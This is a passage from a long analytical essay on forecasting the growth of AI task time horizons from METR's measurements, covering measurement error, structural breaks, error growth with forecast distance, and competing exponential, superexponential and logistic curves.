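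Another correction goes in the opposite direction. METR averages only the successful human attempts, so a task that many people tried and failed can look shorter than it is. ErnestScribbler found that counting the failures raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. Including uncertainty in the human times also widens the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. The upward and downward adjustments partly offset each other, but nobody has yet combined them into one estimate. Forecasters should therefore treat the level as uncertain in both directions, even though most of Barry's alternatives lower it.

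### Errors that shift the line and errors that tilt it

An error shared by every horizon shifts the whole trend line and moves the forecast date by the same number of days, however far ahead the forecast reaches. An error that grows with task length changes the line's slope, so the error in the forecast date increases with every doubling still to go. The table compares the two for the January 2026 forecast, using the figures from ErnestScribbler's reanalysis: a factor of 2.3 for a systematic error in the human times, and 10% as the limit for the doubling time.

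| Target | Doublings to go | Every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3 | Doubling time wrong by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 0.6 | 157 days | 8 days |
| 167 hours | 5.0 | 157 days | 65 days |
| 2,000 hours | 8.6 | 157 days | 112 days |

On these figures, the shared error in the human times affects the forecast more than the tilt does until the target is 12 doublings away, at a horizon of about 11 working years. Most forecasts that anyone would act on have closer targets than that. But the 10% covers only the variations that ErnestScribbler tried, and other errors could tilt the line further.

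Most of the effects that Barry found tilt the fitted line. The choice of curve, the noise in the human times and the handful of public tasks all affect the horizon estimates for the newest models far more than those for older ones. The regularization mistake lowered one end of the line and raised the other. If only the newest horizons are too high, the line is too steep, and the forecast date is too early by an amount that grows the further ahead the forecast reaches.

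The opposite bias could arise if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers, who finish faster than typical professionals. The listed times for long tasks would then be too short, the measured horizons of recent AIs too low, and the true doubling time shorter than the measured one. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data and has asked METR for it.

The switch from TH1 to TH1.1 shows how much a new set of tasks can change the slope of the trend. Between the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, a span of 2.7 years, the horizon grew by 5.7 doublings under TH1 and 6.5 under TH1.1. The models and their release dates were the same, so the extra growth came from measurement. The estimated doubling time also fell, from 165 days to 131 for the trend since 2023 and from 109 days to 89 for the trend since 2024.

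METR changed its testing software at the same time, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, a program from the UK AI Security Institute. The new software seems to explain little of the difference, since o3's horizon on the new tasks was 116 minutes with the old software and 119 minutes with the new. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it didn't select them by a rigid rule.

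The new doubling time of 131 days is just inside TH1's 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. That interval covers the variation expected if all the tasks were replaced, but METR kept most of them. Such a large shift after a partial replacement suggests that the interval is, if anything, too narrow for comparing task collections. The slope will probably change again whenever METR adds harder tasks.

### Does a longer task always mean a harder one?

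METR's logistic curve assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AIs by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Their first model replaces the logarithm of task length with a flexible curve, f:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here α is the ability of one AI, while β and f are the same for all AIs. The curve f converts human time into difficulty for an AI, and it never falls as human time increases. If f were a straight line, this would be METR's logistic curve with a shared slope.

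Their second model comes from item-response theory, the statistics that testing agencies use to estimate students' abilities and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Each task has its own difficulty, scattered around f, and tasks in the same family can be unusually hard or easy as a group. The model also accounts for the tendency of repeated attempts at a task to have the same result.

To compare the models, Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 families into five groups and predicted each group's results from the other four. Both of their models predicted better than the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 measures they used, although for most individual AIs the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The improvement was largest for AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest AIs, all three fits are nearly the same, so a better curve does not remove the uncertainty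 near the ceiling.

The fitted f is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Within that range, longer tasks are hardly any harder for an AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

This doesn't invalidate METR's trend. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the AIs' abilities (the α values) without converting them into hours. Once rescaled, these values matched METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). Each AI's fit uses its results on every task, so the flat stretch has only a limited effect on it. METR's line may be better understood as a measure of general ability at software tasks, which happens to match human time fairly well over most of the range.

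A forecast to 167 hours depends on that match continuing beyond 30 hours, where TH1.1 has no tasks. Nguyen and Fithian warn that this isn't guaranteed, and that f may again be unusually flat or steep for longer tasks. In the January 2026 forecast, going from 30 hours to 167 takes 2.5 doublings, or 325 days at the usual pace. If each doubling required half as much improvement in ability as before, the crossing date would come 162 days earlier. If each required twice as much, it would come 325 days later. Intervals based on the existing tasks include neither possibility.

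Cotra gives a reason to expect a flatter stretch. A one-hour task such as fixing a bug is nearly impossible to divide among several people, but a month-long software project often consists of smaller pieces. An AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much larger projects by splitting them up and keeping good records. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people on a large project benefit from understanding the whole project, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has suggested measuring a task's difficulty by how long it would take a team instead of how long it would take one person.

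The link between human time and difficulty is also weaker for other kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time correlates weakly with AI success on tasks that involve understanding videos.

### The November 2026 collection

METR's next task collection, TH2, came out in November 2026 with tasks far longer than those in TH1.1. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. That is longer than any task in TH1.1 and well above the 16 hours at which METR had stopped trusting its measurements.

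Longer tasks raise the test's ceiling, but timing people on them takes many hours of skilled work. METR typically has about four people attempt each task. At 167 hours per attempt, four month-long tasks would take 2,672 hours, more than all the human attempts in the original study. Estimating the times takes much less work, but it brings back the errors that Barry found at the top of TH1.1.

TH2 also includes more open-ended work that a program can't check automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two examples. In one, AIs designed new tests of AI capabilities, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, AIs scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Someone has to judge the quality of work like this, so it is harder to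 reduce to the passes and failures that a time horizon requires. Kinniment and colleagues describe the capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure" in the title of their November update.

The new tasks also complicate comparisons with the older trend. The doubling time fell by about 21 days, from 131 in January 2026 to about 110 in November. When METR replaced TH1 with TH1.1, the doubling time had changed by 34 days with almost no change in the AIs. The shorter doubling time in November therefore does not by itself show that progress has sped up.

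## When the pace itself changes

The intervals calculated so far assume that the time horizon keeps doubling at one steady pace, and that forecasters are only unsure what that pace is. METR's January 2026 results contain three estimates of the pace, each based on data that starts in a different year, and each gives a different date for the time horizon to reach 167 hours.

| Models included | Doubling time | Time for 4.97 doublings | Crossing date |
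|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 440 days | February 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 651 days | September 2027 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 977 days | July 2028 |

The choice of starting year can move the forecast date by more than 17 months. That is more than the uncertainty within the fit to data since 2023, where METR's 95% interval for the doubling time spreads the date over about nine months, or 13 when uncertainty in the starting level is included.

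Treating the three paces as equally likely is a rough way to include that choice in the interval. The three dates have a standard deviation of 221 days, compared with 98 days for the errors within a single fit, which gives a combined standard deviation of 242 days. Equal weights are arbitrary, and the three fits share data. The spread may also be too small, because every row starts from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that o3 was already above the line fitted since 2019 (p = 0.006), and a forecast starting from that lower line would reach the target later still.

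Cotra faced the same choice in January 2026. The long-run pace implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of the year, but recent progress might have been faster, so Cotra raised the median to 24. Extrapolating from 289 minutes with METR's older TH1 figures gives 20 hours on the trend since 2019, 26 on the trend since 2023 and 62 on the trend since 2024. Cotra's 80th percentile was 40 hours, well below the 62 hours implied by the fastest trend.

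### Short records and long ones

A short record reflects the current pace but contains few models. In the earlier example of 11 models spread evenly over 2.7 years, the slope has a standard error of 0.14 doublings a year. Keeping only the later half of the period leaves six models and raises the standard error to 0.35. The multiplier from Student's t distribution is also larger with six models, so the 95% interval triples, from ± 0.32 to ± 0.98 doublings a year.

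METR's estimates of the doubling time have been much less stable when based on a short record. Between March 2025 and January 2026, the long-run estimate fell from 212 days to 196, a change of 7%. For recent models, Kwa and colleagues first calculated 143 days, using models released in 2024. By January 2026, METR's estimate for models released since 2024 was 109 days with the old tasks and 89 with the new ones, a total drop of 38% from the original 143. Some of that drop may be real acceleration during 2025, but part of it came from the change in tasks.

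A long record has the opposite problem, because if the pace changes halfway through, the fitted slope is the average of the old pace and the new one. Suppose the horizon first grew by 1.9 doublings a year and then by 4.1, METR's figures for the periods since 2019 and since 2024. The fitted line would have a slope of 3.0, and its forecast would fall short by another 1.1 doublings every year. The slope's confidence interval could still be narrow.

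Whether to drop the older data depends on how much the pace changed. In the 11-model example, dropping the older half gives a better estimate of the current slope if the pace changed midway by more than about 0.65 doublings a year. If it changed by less, keeping the older half is better because it reduces the noise by more than it biases the slope.

### Testing for a break

Statisticians call a lasting change in a trend a structural break. To test for one, a forecaster fits a line that may bend on some date t_b:

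log₂ H(t) = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − t_b)

Before t_b the pace is b, and afterwards it is b + c. The forecaster divides the estimate of c by its standard error and checks whether the result is larger than chance would usually produce. The related Chow test fits a separate line to each period, which also allows the level to jump, and compares the two lines' squared errors with those of a single line.

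With a handful of frontier models, these tests miss most changes that matter. For the 11-model example with a bend in the middle, c has a standard error of 0.56 doublings a year, so the estimate has to exceed about 1.3 to be significant at the 5% level. The test would detect a change four times out of five only if the true change were about 1.8 doublings a year, almost as large as METR's long-run pace. A change of 0.65 is already enough to make the older data harmful, but the test would detect it less than one time in five. A forecaster who waits for a significant result before shortening the record will usually wait too long.

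Forecasters can also detect a break that never happened. The calculation above assumes that the forecaster knew the date of the break in advance. Someone who picks the date where the graph seems to bend most sharply and tests only that date will too often find a break in a straight trend, so a search over dates needs a stricter threshold. Even a real bend in the measurements can come from the benchmark, for example if its longest tasks are too easy for their listed length.

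Kwa and colleagues reported evidence both for and against a recent change of pace. The o3 model lies above the long-run line, which suggests a faster recent trend, and this result held when they used continuous scores instead of passes and failures. Without the tasks that take people under a minute, growth from 2023 to 2025 was about 20% faster than the rate since 2019. But when they extended that 2023–2025 trend backward, it agreed with the earlier models, as one would expect if the pace had not changed. They also calculated horizons from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, and got a doubling time of around 70 days, about half the 143 days that their own tasks gave for 2024 models. They suspect that the benchmark underestimates how long people take on its easier problems, which would make the trend look steeper.

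### How the error grows when the trend wanders

A break is a single sudden change. The pace could instead drift a little every year, or lasting gains and losses could shift the horizon while the underlying pace stays the same. Each possibility makes errors grow at a different rate with the forecast distance, τ (tau), measured in years.

With steady growth, scatter around the trend line adds the same error at any forecast distance τ, while an error in the estimated pace adds an error proportional to τ. In a random walk, each year's shock is permanent, so shocks accumulate. The variances of independent shocks add up, so the variance of the forecast error is proportional to τ and the standard error to √τ.

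If the pace itself follows a random walk, the error grows faster still. A shock to the pace in the first year changes the level in every year after it, so after τ years it has moved the level by τ times its own size. The next year's shock has had one year less to act, and so on. If q is the standard deviation of one year's shock to the pace, the variance is

q² × (1² + 2² + … + τ²) ≈ q² × τ³ / 3

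and the standard error grows with the 3/2 power of distance. The table sets each error to 0.3 doublings at one year, to compare how they grow from there.

| Source of error | Grows with | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter around a known line | (constant) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Random walk in the level | √τ | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Error in a fixed pace | τ | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
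| Random walk in the pace | τ^(3/2) | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 9.5 |

A real forecast can contain all four, and a few years of data are hardly enough to tell them apart. Which is largest matters little one year ahead, but at ten years a wandering pace leaves an error of 9.5 doublings, a factor of about 700 in hours.

Suppose that, in the January 2026 forecast, the pace typically changes by 0.5 doublings per year from one year to the next. That figure is a guess, but METR's fits to data since 2019 and since 2024 differ by more than four times as much. These changes contribute an error of about 90 days to the crossing date for 167 hours, which raises the total standard deviation from 98 days to 133. For the 2,000-hour target, they contribute about 200 days, which raises the total from 137 days to 245.

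### A test on 53 technologies

AI's record is too short to show which kind of error dominates, but older technologies have longer ones. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used them to test how quickly forecasts go wrong. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here μ is the average yearly change, called the drift, and nₜ is a random shock with standard deviation σ. Their forecast starts from the latest cost and adds the average change over the past m years for each year ahead. A regression forecast starts from the fitted line instead, on the assumption that a value above the line is temporary. (Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's measured horizon, as the January 2026 forecast does, follows the random-walk approach.)

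The forecast goes wrong for two reasons. Future shocks add up to a variance of σ² × τ. The estimated drift is an average of m yearly changes, so it has a variance of σ²/m, and its error repeats for τ years, which multiplies that variance by τ². Together they give

error variance = σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

The accumulated shocks and the error in the drift are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back. With five yearly changes, the standard error is 1.1σ after one year, 3.2σ after five and 10σ after 20. METR's record since GPT-4 was about 2.7 years long when it released TH1.1, so the error in the drift would exceed the accumulated shocks after another 2.7 years. The 167-hour target was closer, at 1.8 years.

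Farmer and Lafond collected cost or price data on 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, plastics, beer and DNA sequencing, and kept the 53 that had improved by a statistically significant amount. Many of the series had only 15 or 20 yearly values. For each possible past date, they estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes and forecast every later year for which they had data. This procedure, called hindcasting, produced 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

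The errors grew with distance much as τ + τ²/m predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula gives for independent shocks. Shocks in consecutive years tended to go in the same direction, so they canceled out less often than they would if they were independent. Farmer and Lafond therefore let a fraction θ of each year's shock carry over into the next year. A θ of 0.63 matched the errors over the whole 20 years, and the tests firmly rejected a θ of zero. At long distances, the carry-over widens the standard error by about 30 to 40%. The individual series gave a much lower average θ of 0.25, so the value of 0.63 may be making up for something else missing from the model.

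Farmer and Lafond saw no strong sign that forecast errors grew faster than the formula predicts, as they would if the drift itself followed a random walk. They had expected to see such behavior in the data, and they say in a footnote that processes with a varying drift, whose squared errors grow faster than τ², are plausible and easy to construct. The hindcasts include whatever structural breaks these technologies went through, and Farmer and Lafond concluded that breaks happen but are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. Longer records gave better forecasts, up to the 16 years they could test properly.

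Those results favor fitting the trend over a long period, and so favor METR's pace since 2019 over its pace since 2024. But the technologies in the sample are only loosely comparable to AI. DNA sequencing, which improved the fastest, became 57% cheaper each year, and a doubling time of 131 days is more than twice as fast on a logarithmic scale. Faster-improving technologies in the sample also had larger shocks, roughly in proportion to their rate of improvement. If that relationship held for METR's trend, a typical yearly shock would be about two doublings, much more than the scatter of its models suggests. AI is also starting to take over the research that improves it, unlike plastics or solar panels.

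The method can still give useful long-range forecasts when the record is long and the technology's progress is fairly steady. Farmer and Lafond used 33 years of data on solar panels, whose price had fallen by about 10% a year, to estimate a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

### What could slow the trend

Growth in computing power is one of the main inputs to AI progress, and it has slowed. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. If, for illustration, half of the horizon's pace came from growth in computing power and that growth halved, the doubling time would lengthen from 131 days to 174, and the January 2026 forecast would move about seven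 months later.

Growth in chip sales slowed in 2024, but this hasn't yet had a visible effect of that size, and METR's trend has been steepest since then. The leading developers' computing budgets have grown faster than chip sales. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, while OpenAI's spending has tripled each year. Newer chips are also better at running AI agents than their raw speed suggests. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. More agents can help with research, but they don't replace the computing power needed to train larger models.

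Progress could also slow when developers can no longer rapidly expand reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and its developers reward success. They began to expand it rapidly with the reasoning models of 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering. This added little to the total cost while reinforcement learning was a small part of training. A tenfold increase raises the total training budget by 9% if reinforcement learning starts at 1% of it, but by 450% if it starts at half. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share, it can only grow about as fast as the whole budget.

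On this account, the fast trend since 2024 is partly a one-time gain, and the pace should fall back towards the long-run doubling time of about seven months. Some forecasters expected this in 2026 or 2027. The argument about costs is sound but includes no date for the slowdown, and recent results don't yet show one. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. That score was a record and above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

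### What could speed it up

AI systems now do part of the research that improves AI, and the best evidence on how much this matters comes from one company. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to a summary of the assessment, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

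That range is METR's judgment, not a calculated confidence interval. A target that was two years away at the old pace would take about 18 months at 1.3 times that pace, 12 months at twice the pace and 8 months at three times. So even for someone who fully accepts the assessment, the latest date is more than twice as far away as the earliest.

The main public measurement behind the claim of a faster pace is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Estimates from METR's alternative analyses ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for the gap: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The benchmarks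 are also close to saturation, which makes differences between the newest models harder to measure.

Part of the speed-up is visible only in models that Anthropic has not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI) says that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, followed by a return to the old rate of progress. That explanation no longer fits once the internal models are included. Outside forecasters who fit a trend to public releases would therefore learn of a change in pace later than the people causing it.

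METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thinks other factors helped in late 2025. Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. The twofold figure therefore deserves less confidence than a published benchmark trend, but the acceleration may also have begun before outsiders noticed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

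In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backward from a doubling in the pace of overall progress to the speed-up in researchers' labor it would require. Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labor and computing power to test ideas. If labor and experiments matter about equally, the speed-up in labor has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about four to nine times.

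Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra points out that AI must therefore contribute more and more just to hold the new pace, and puts the current speed-up in labor at perhaps tenfold, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold. Progress keeps accelerating if the models' contribution grows faster than the remaining ideas get harder, and slows if it grows more slowly.

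*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models this contest with computing power and the number of human researchers held fixed. Progress accelerates by itself only if AI improves quickly enough in both the share of research tasks it can do and its efficiency, meaning the amount of research it does per unit of computing power. The rate of return on each must be above one. The estimate for the share of tasks is 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. For efficiency it is 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of the simulations. It occurred in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which could hold progress back. Existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so the 49% mostly reflects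 uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves.

METR's time-horizon trend is slow to show a recent change of pace because it is a line fitted to several years of data. Suppose the horizon had doubled every 131 days from March 2023 until October 2025 and then twice as fast until November 2026. If models were spread evenly over the period, the fitted pace would rise by only about 20%, and the fitted doubling time would fall to 109 days. METR's November 2026 estimate of about 110 days could therefore reflect a recent doubling of the pace, the switch to TH2's new tasks, or both.

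## Exponential, superexponential and logistic curves through the same data

The pace of growth can hold steady, jump or vary randomly. It can also change by a rule, with each doubling of the time horizon taking slightly less time than the last, or slightly more. The trend then follows a different curve, so a forecaster has to choose a curve before extending it. Several curves fit METR's measurements almost equally well but reach distant targets years apart.

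### The formulas

H₀ is the initial horizon, D is the initial doubling time, and T is the time since the start. The growth rate in the table is the proportional increase per unit of time, and 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2.

| Curve | Horizon H after time T | Growth rate | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | H₀ × 2^(T/D) | 0.693/D | keeps one pace forever |
| Hyperbolic | H₀ / (1 − T/S)^m | m/(S − T) | becomes infinite at time S |
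| Log-quadratic | H₀ × 2^(T/D + cT²) | 0.693 × (1/D + 2cT) | speeds up forever but stays finite |
| Logistic | L / (1 + e^(−g(T − M))) | g × (1 − H/L) | levels off at the ceiling L |

The hyperbolic curve is superexponential, and so is the log-quadratic curve when c is positive. In the logistic curve, g is the growth rate far below the ceiling and M is the time when the horizon reaches half of L. The logistic curve has the same S-shape as METR's success curve, but it relates the horizon to the date, while METR's curve relates success to task length.

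Forecasters often describe the hyperbolic curve by its doublings. If each takes r times as long as the one before, n doublings take D + Dr + Dr² and so on, which adds up to

T(n) = D × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

When r is below 1, this sum approaches a finite limit, S = D/(1 − r), as n grows, so the horizon becomes infinite at time S. For r = 0.9 and a first doubling of 131 days, S is 1,310 days and the exponent m is about 6.6. A plain hyperbola, with m = 1, rises far more abruptly because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. When r is above 1, growth slows down but has no ceiling.

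### How quickly the curves separate

The table starts from the January 2026 forecast's horizon of 320 minutes and doubling time of 131 days. It shows how many days the horizon takes to double two, five and ten times. The 10% changes are illustrative, not estimates.

| Doublings | Horizon reached | Each doubling 10% shorter | All equal | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 hours | 249 days | 262 days | 275 days |
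| 5 | 171 hours | 536 days | 655 days | 800 days |
| 10 | 5,461 hours | 853 days | 1,310 days | 2,088 days |

Five doublings bring task length just past the 167-hour target, between mid-May 2027 and early February 2028. Ten doublings bring it to 2.7 working years, between late March 2028 and August 2031. By the time the steady curve completes its tenth doubling, the curve with shrinking doublings has already reached infinity.

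The curves start out close because the first doubling takes the same time on all of them. The second doubling differs in length from the steady curve's by 10%, the third by about 20%, and these differences add up. If D is the length of the first doubling in days and r is the ratio of each doubling's length to the previous one's, the gap between a bent curve and the steady one after n doublings is roughly D × (1 − r) × n(n − 1)/2 days. This gap grows with nearly the square of how far ahead the forecast reaches, while the forecast error from a wrong doubling time grows only in proportion to it.

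A ceiling is even harder to detect in advance. A logistic curve's relative growth rate falls by the fraction H/L, where H is the current level and L is the ceiling, so at one fifth of the ceiling growth has slowed by only 20%. METR's interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time is consistent with a pace 19% lower or 22% higher than the central estimate, so the slowdown would be about as large as the error in the measured rate.

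If the true ceiling were 1,000 hours, growth would have slowed by 0.5% by the time the horizon reached 320 minutes, and the horizon would reach 167 hours after 681 days, a month later than on the exponential. With a ceiling of 200 hours, growth would have slowed by 2.7% at the same point, and the horizon would take 960 days to reach 167 hours. With a ceiling of 150 hours, growth would have slowed by 3.6%, and the horizon would never reach 167 hours. Nobody could distinguish these three cases using measurements made in January 2026.

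### Which curve fits the past best?

Kwa and colleagues chose the exponential because it fitted very well with only two parameters, while straight-line and hyperbolic fits were poor. They rejected more flexible curves because they had only 12 frontier models. One was a double exponential, in which the logarithm of the horizon grows exponentially. It can closely match an ordinary exponential, so it can never fit worse, and a slightly better fit would be little evidence for it. They also rejected a logistic curve because they saw no sign of levelling off. METR adds that when the data cover only the left side of a logistic curve, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of its ceiling.

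*Think Fast* (June 2026) also finds that the exponential fits best, but less decisively, with an R² of 0.87 against 0.82 for the hyperbolic curve and 0.46 for the straight line. Its hyperbolic fit was also unstable under resampling. However, a poor fit for a plain hyperbola is only weak evidence against milder acceleration. On a plain hyperbola, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so over the almost twelve doublings between GPT-2 and o3, the last would have taken about a two-thousandth as long as the first. If each doubling were only 5% or 10% shorter than the one before, the curve would accelerate far more gradually.

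Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that the trend might already be flattening. They fitted a logistic curve to 15 frontier models, the newest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth in hours stops speeding up, fell on 6 June 2025. The curve typically missed the data by about 5 minutes, compared with about 18 for METR's exponential (mean squared errors of 27 and 340).

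The way that comparison is set up favors the logistic curve. Ge and colleagues fitted the curve to the horizon in minutes, while METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. In minutes, a 10% miss on GPT-5's 137-minute horizon adds about 190 to the sum of squares, while a tenfold miss on GPT-2's two seconds adds less than 0.1. The early models therefore barely affect the result, and a curve tuned to the last few fits better. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested the curve only on the data they fitted it to.

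Later measurements have ruled out the paper's simple logistic curve. That curve inflects in mid-2025, when horizons were around two hours, and a logistic curve inflects at half its ceiling, so the fit implies a ceiling of roughly four hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in the month the paper appeared. But a logistic curve with a higher ceiling would fit the longer record just as well, so this failure is only weak evidence about whether a ceiling exists.

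Their more interesting model multiplies two logistic curves, one for the underlying language model and one for its training in step-by-step reasoning. They put the inflection points at November 2024 and June 2026. They proved that a product of many such curves, with evenly spaced inflection points, grows exponentially until the first inflection, then more and more slowly, and levels off after the last. On this account, an exponential trend is a series of S-curves and lasts as long as new ones keep arriving. The model's projections match METR's until about July 2026 and then flatten. METR's November 2026 doubling time of about 110 days shows no such flattening, although a new source of progress could explain that too.

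*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* makes a fairer comparison. It uses one statistical model of tasks and AIs and changes only the curve that the AIs' abilities follow over time. The four curves are a straight line (exponential growth in hours), a quadratic, a power law and a curve that saturates. Each is scored by how well the model predicts data left out of the fit. The scores differed by at most about six points, which the paper treats as a tie, but the curves produced different forecasts.

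| Curve for ability | One-month tasks, mean date | 95% interval | 125-year tasks, mean date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028 – May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 – October 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 – October 2028 | December 2029 | July 2028 – March 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 – January 2029 | June 2030 | December 2028 – January 2033 |

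The saturating curve almost never reaches either target. These dates aren't directly comparable with the January 2026 forecast, because the model estimates horizons differently, but they do become more spread out from the first target to the second. The interval for the straight line doubles in width, from 14 months to 28, and the standard deviation of the three mean dates triples, from about four months to 13.

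The analysis used only METR's TH1.1 results. A METR researcher replied that the older record, back to GPT-2, probably favors a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law. Including the older AI models brought the curves' scores even closer, to within about three points of each other. The fitted power law accelerated, which is some evidence against the possibility that growth has been slowing.

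### Does the shape depend on the scale?

Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that "exponential" describes the unit of measurement as much as the AI. Saying that progress is speeding up requires an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, on which each additional unit represents the same amount of change. No measure of AI capability is known to be an interval scale.

METR's results look linear or exponential depending on what is plotted. The share of tasks that each AI completes rises in close to a straight line until about 2024 and in a steeper straight line afterwards. The horizon calculated from the same results grows exponentially, doubling for about every six percentage points added to that share. This happens because METR's success curve converts results into the logarithm of a horizon, and when all AIs attempt the same tasks, that logarithm closely follows the number of tasks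 they get right.

Lewis suggests that the exponential comes from human completion times, which may grow exponentially as a task gets harder for the person doing it. This would fit the roughly log-normal completion times that psychologists find. Steady gains in AI ability would then produce exponential gains in hours. It would also be odd to treat hours as units of capability, because the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 would then be a greater advance than everything before it. METR's later estimates put their horizons at 293 and 719 minutes.

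Part of this objection does not apply to a crossing date, because the horizon reaches 167 hours on the same day however the vertical axis is labelled. Lewis also accepts that METR measured the human times independently, so the link between score and hours is an empirical finding rather than a convention.

The scale matters when a forecaster chooses a simple curve to extend. GPT-5's time horizon was 214 minutes in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5's was 320 minutes 109 days later. A straight line through those two points reaches 167 hours after 27 years if the horizon is plotted in minutes, but after 2.6 years if its logarithm is plotted. The logarithm is preferable because it has stayed close to a straight line over many doublings. That may not continue beyond the longest tasks, where, as Nguyen and Fithian warned, the time a task takes humans may stop tracking its difficulty for AIs.

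One could also defend hours as an economic unit, because employers pay for labor by the hour. Lewis answers that usefulness has been only loosely related to the horizon. As horizons rose from about one hour to five, the effect METR measured in its studies of programmers went from a 20% slowdown to perhaps a 20% speed-up.

The objection also weakens one piece of evidence for superexponential growth, the apparent acceleration in 2024. Roughly the easiest quarter of METR's tasks are single steps of software work, and most of the rest are longer tasks from a different collection. If the longer tasks separate strong AIs from weak ones more sharply, steady improvement would seem to speed up once AIs scored about 25%, and the trend does bend there. Lewis finds a similar pattern in the Epoch Capabilities Index, where newer benchmarks also separate AIs more sharply, but calls that evidence far from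 conclusive.

### The superexponential curve in AI 2027

The best-known forecast with a superexponential curve is AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) estimated when a leading company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task its best engineers do, much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods extended METR's trend for 80% success. It started from a time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, and gave about 45% weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

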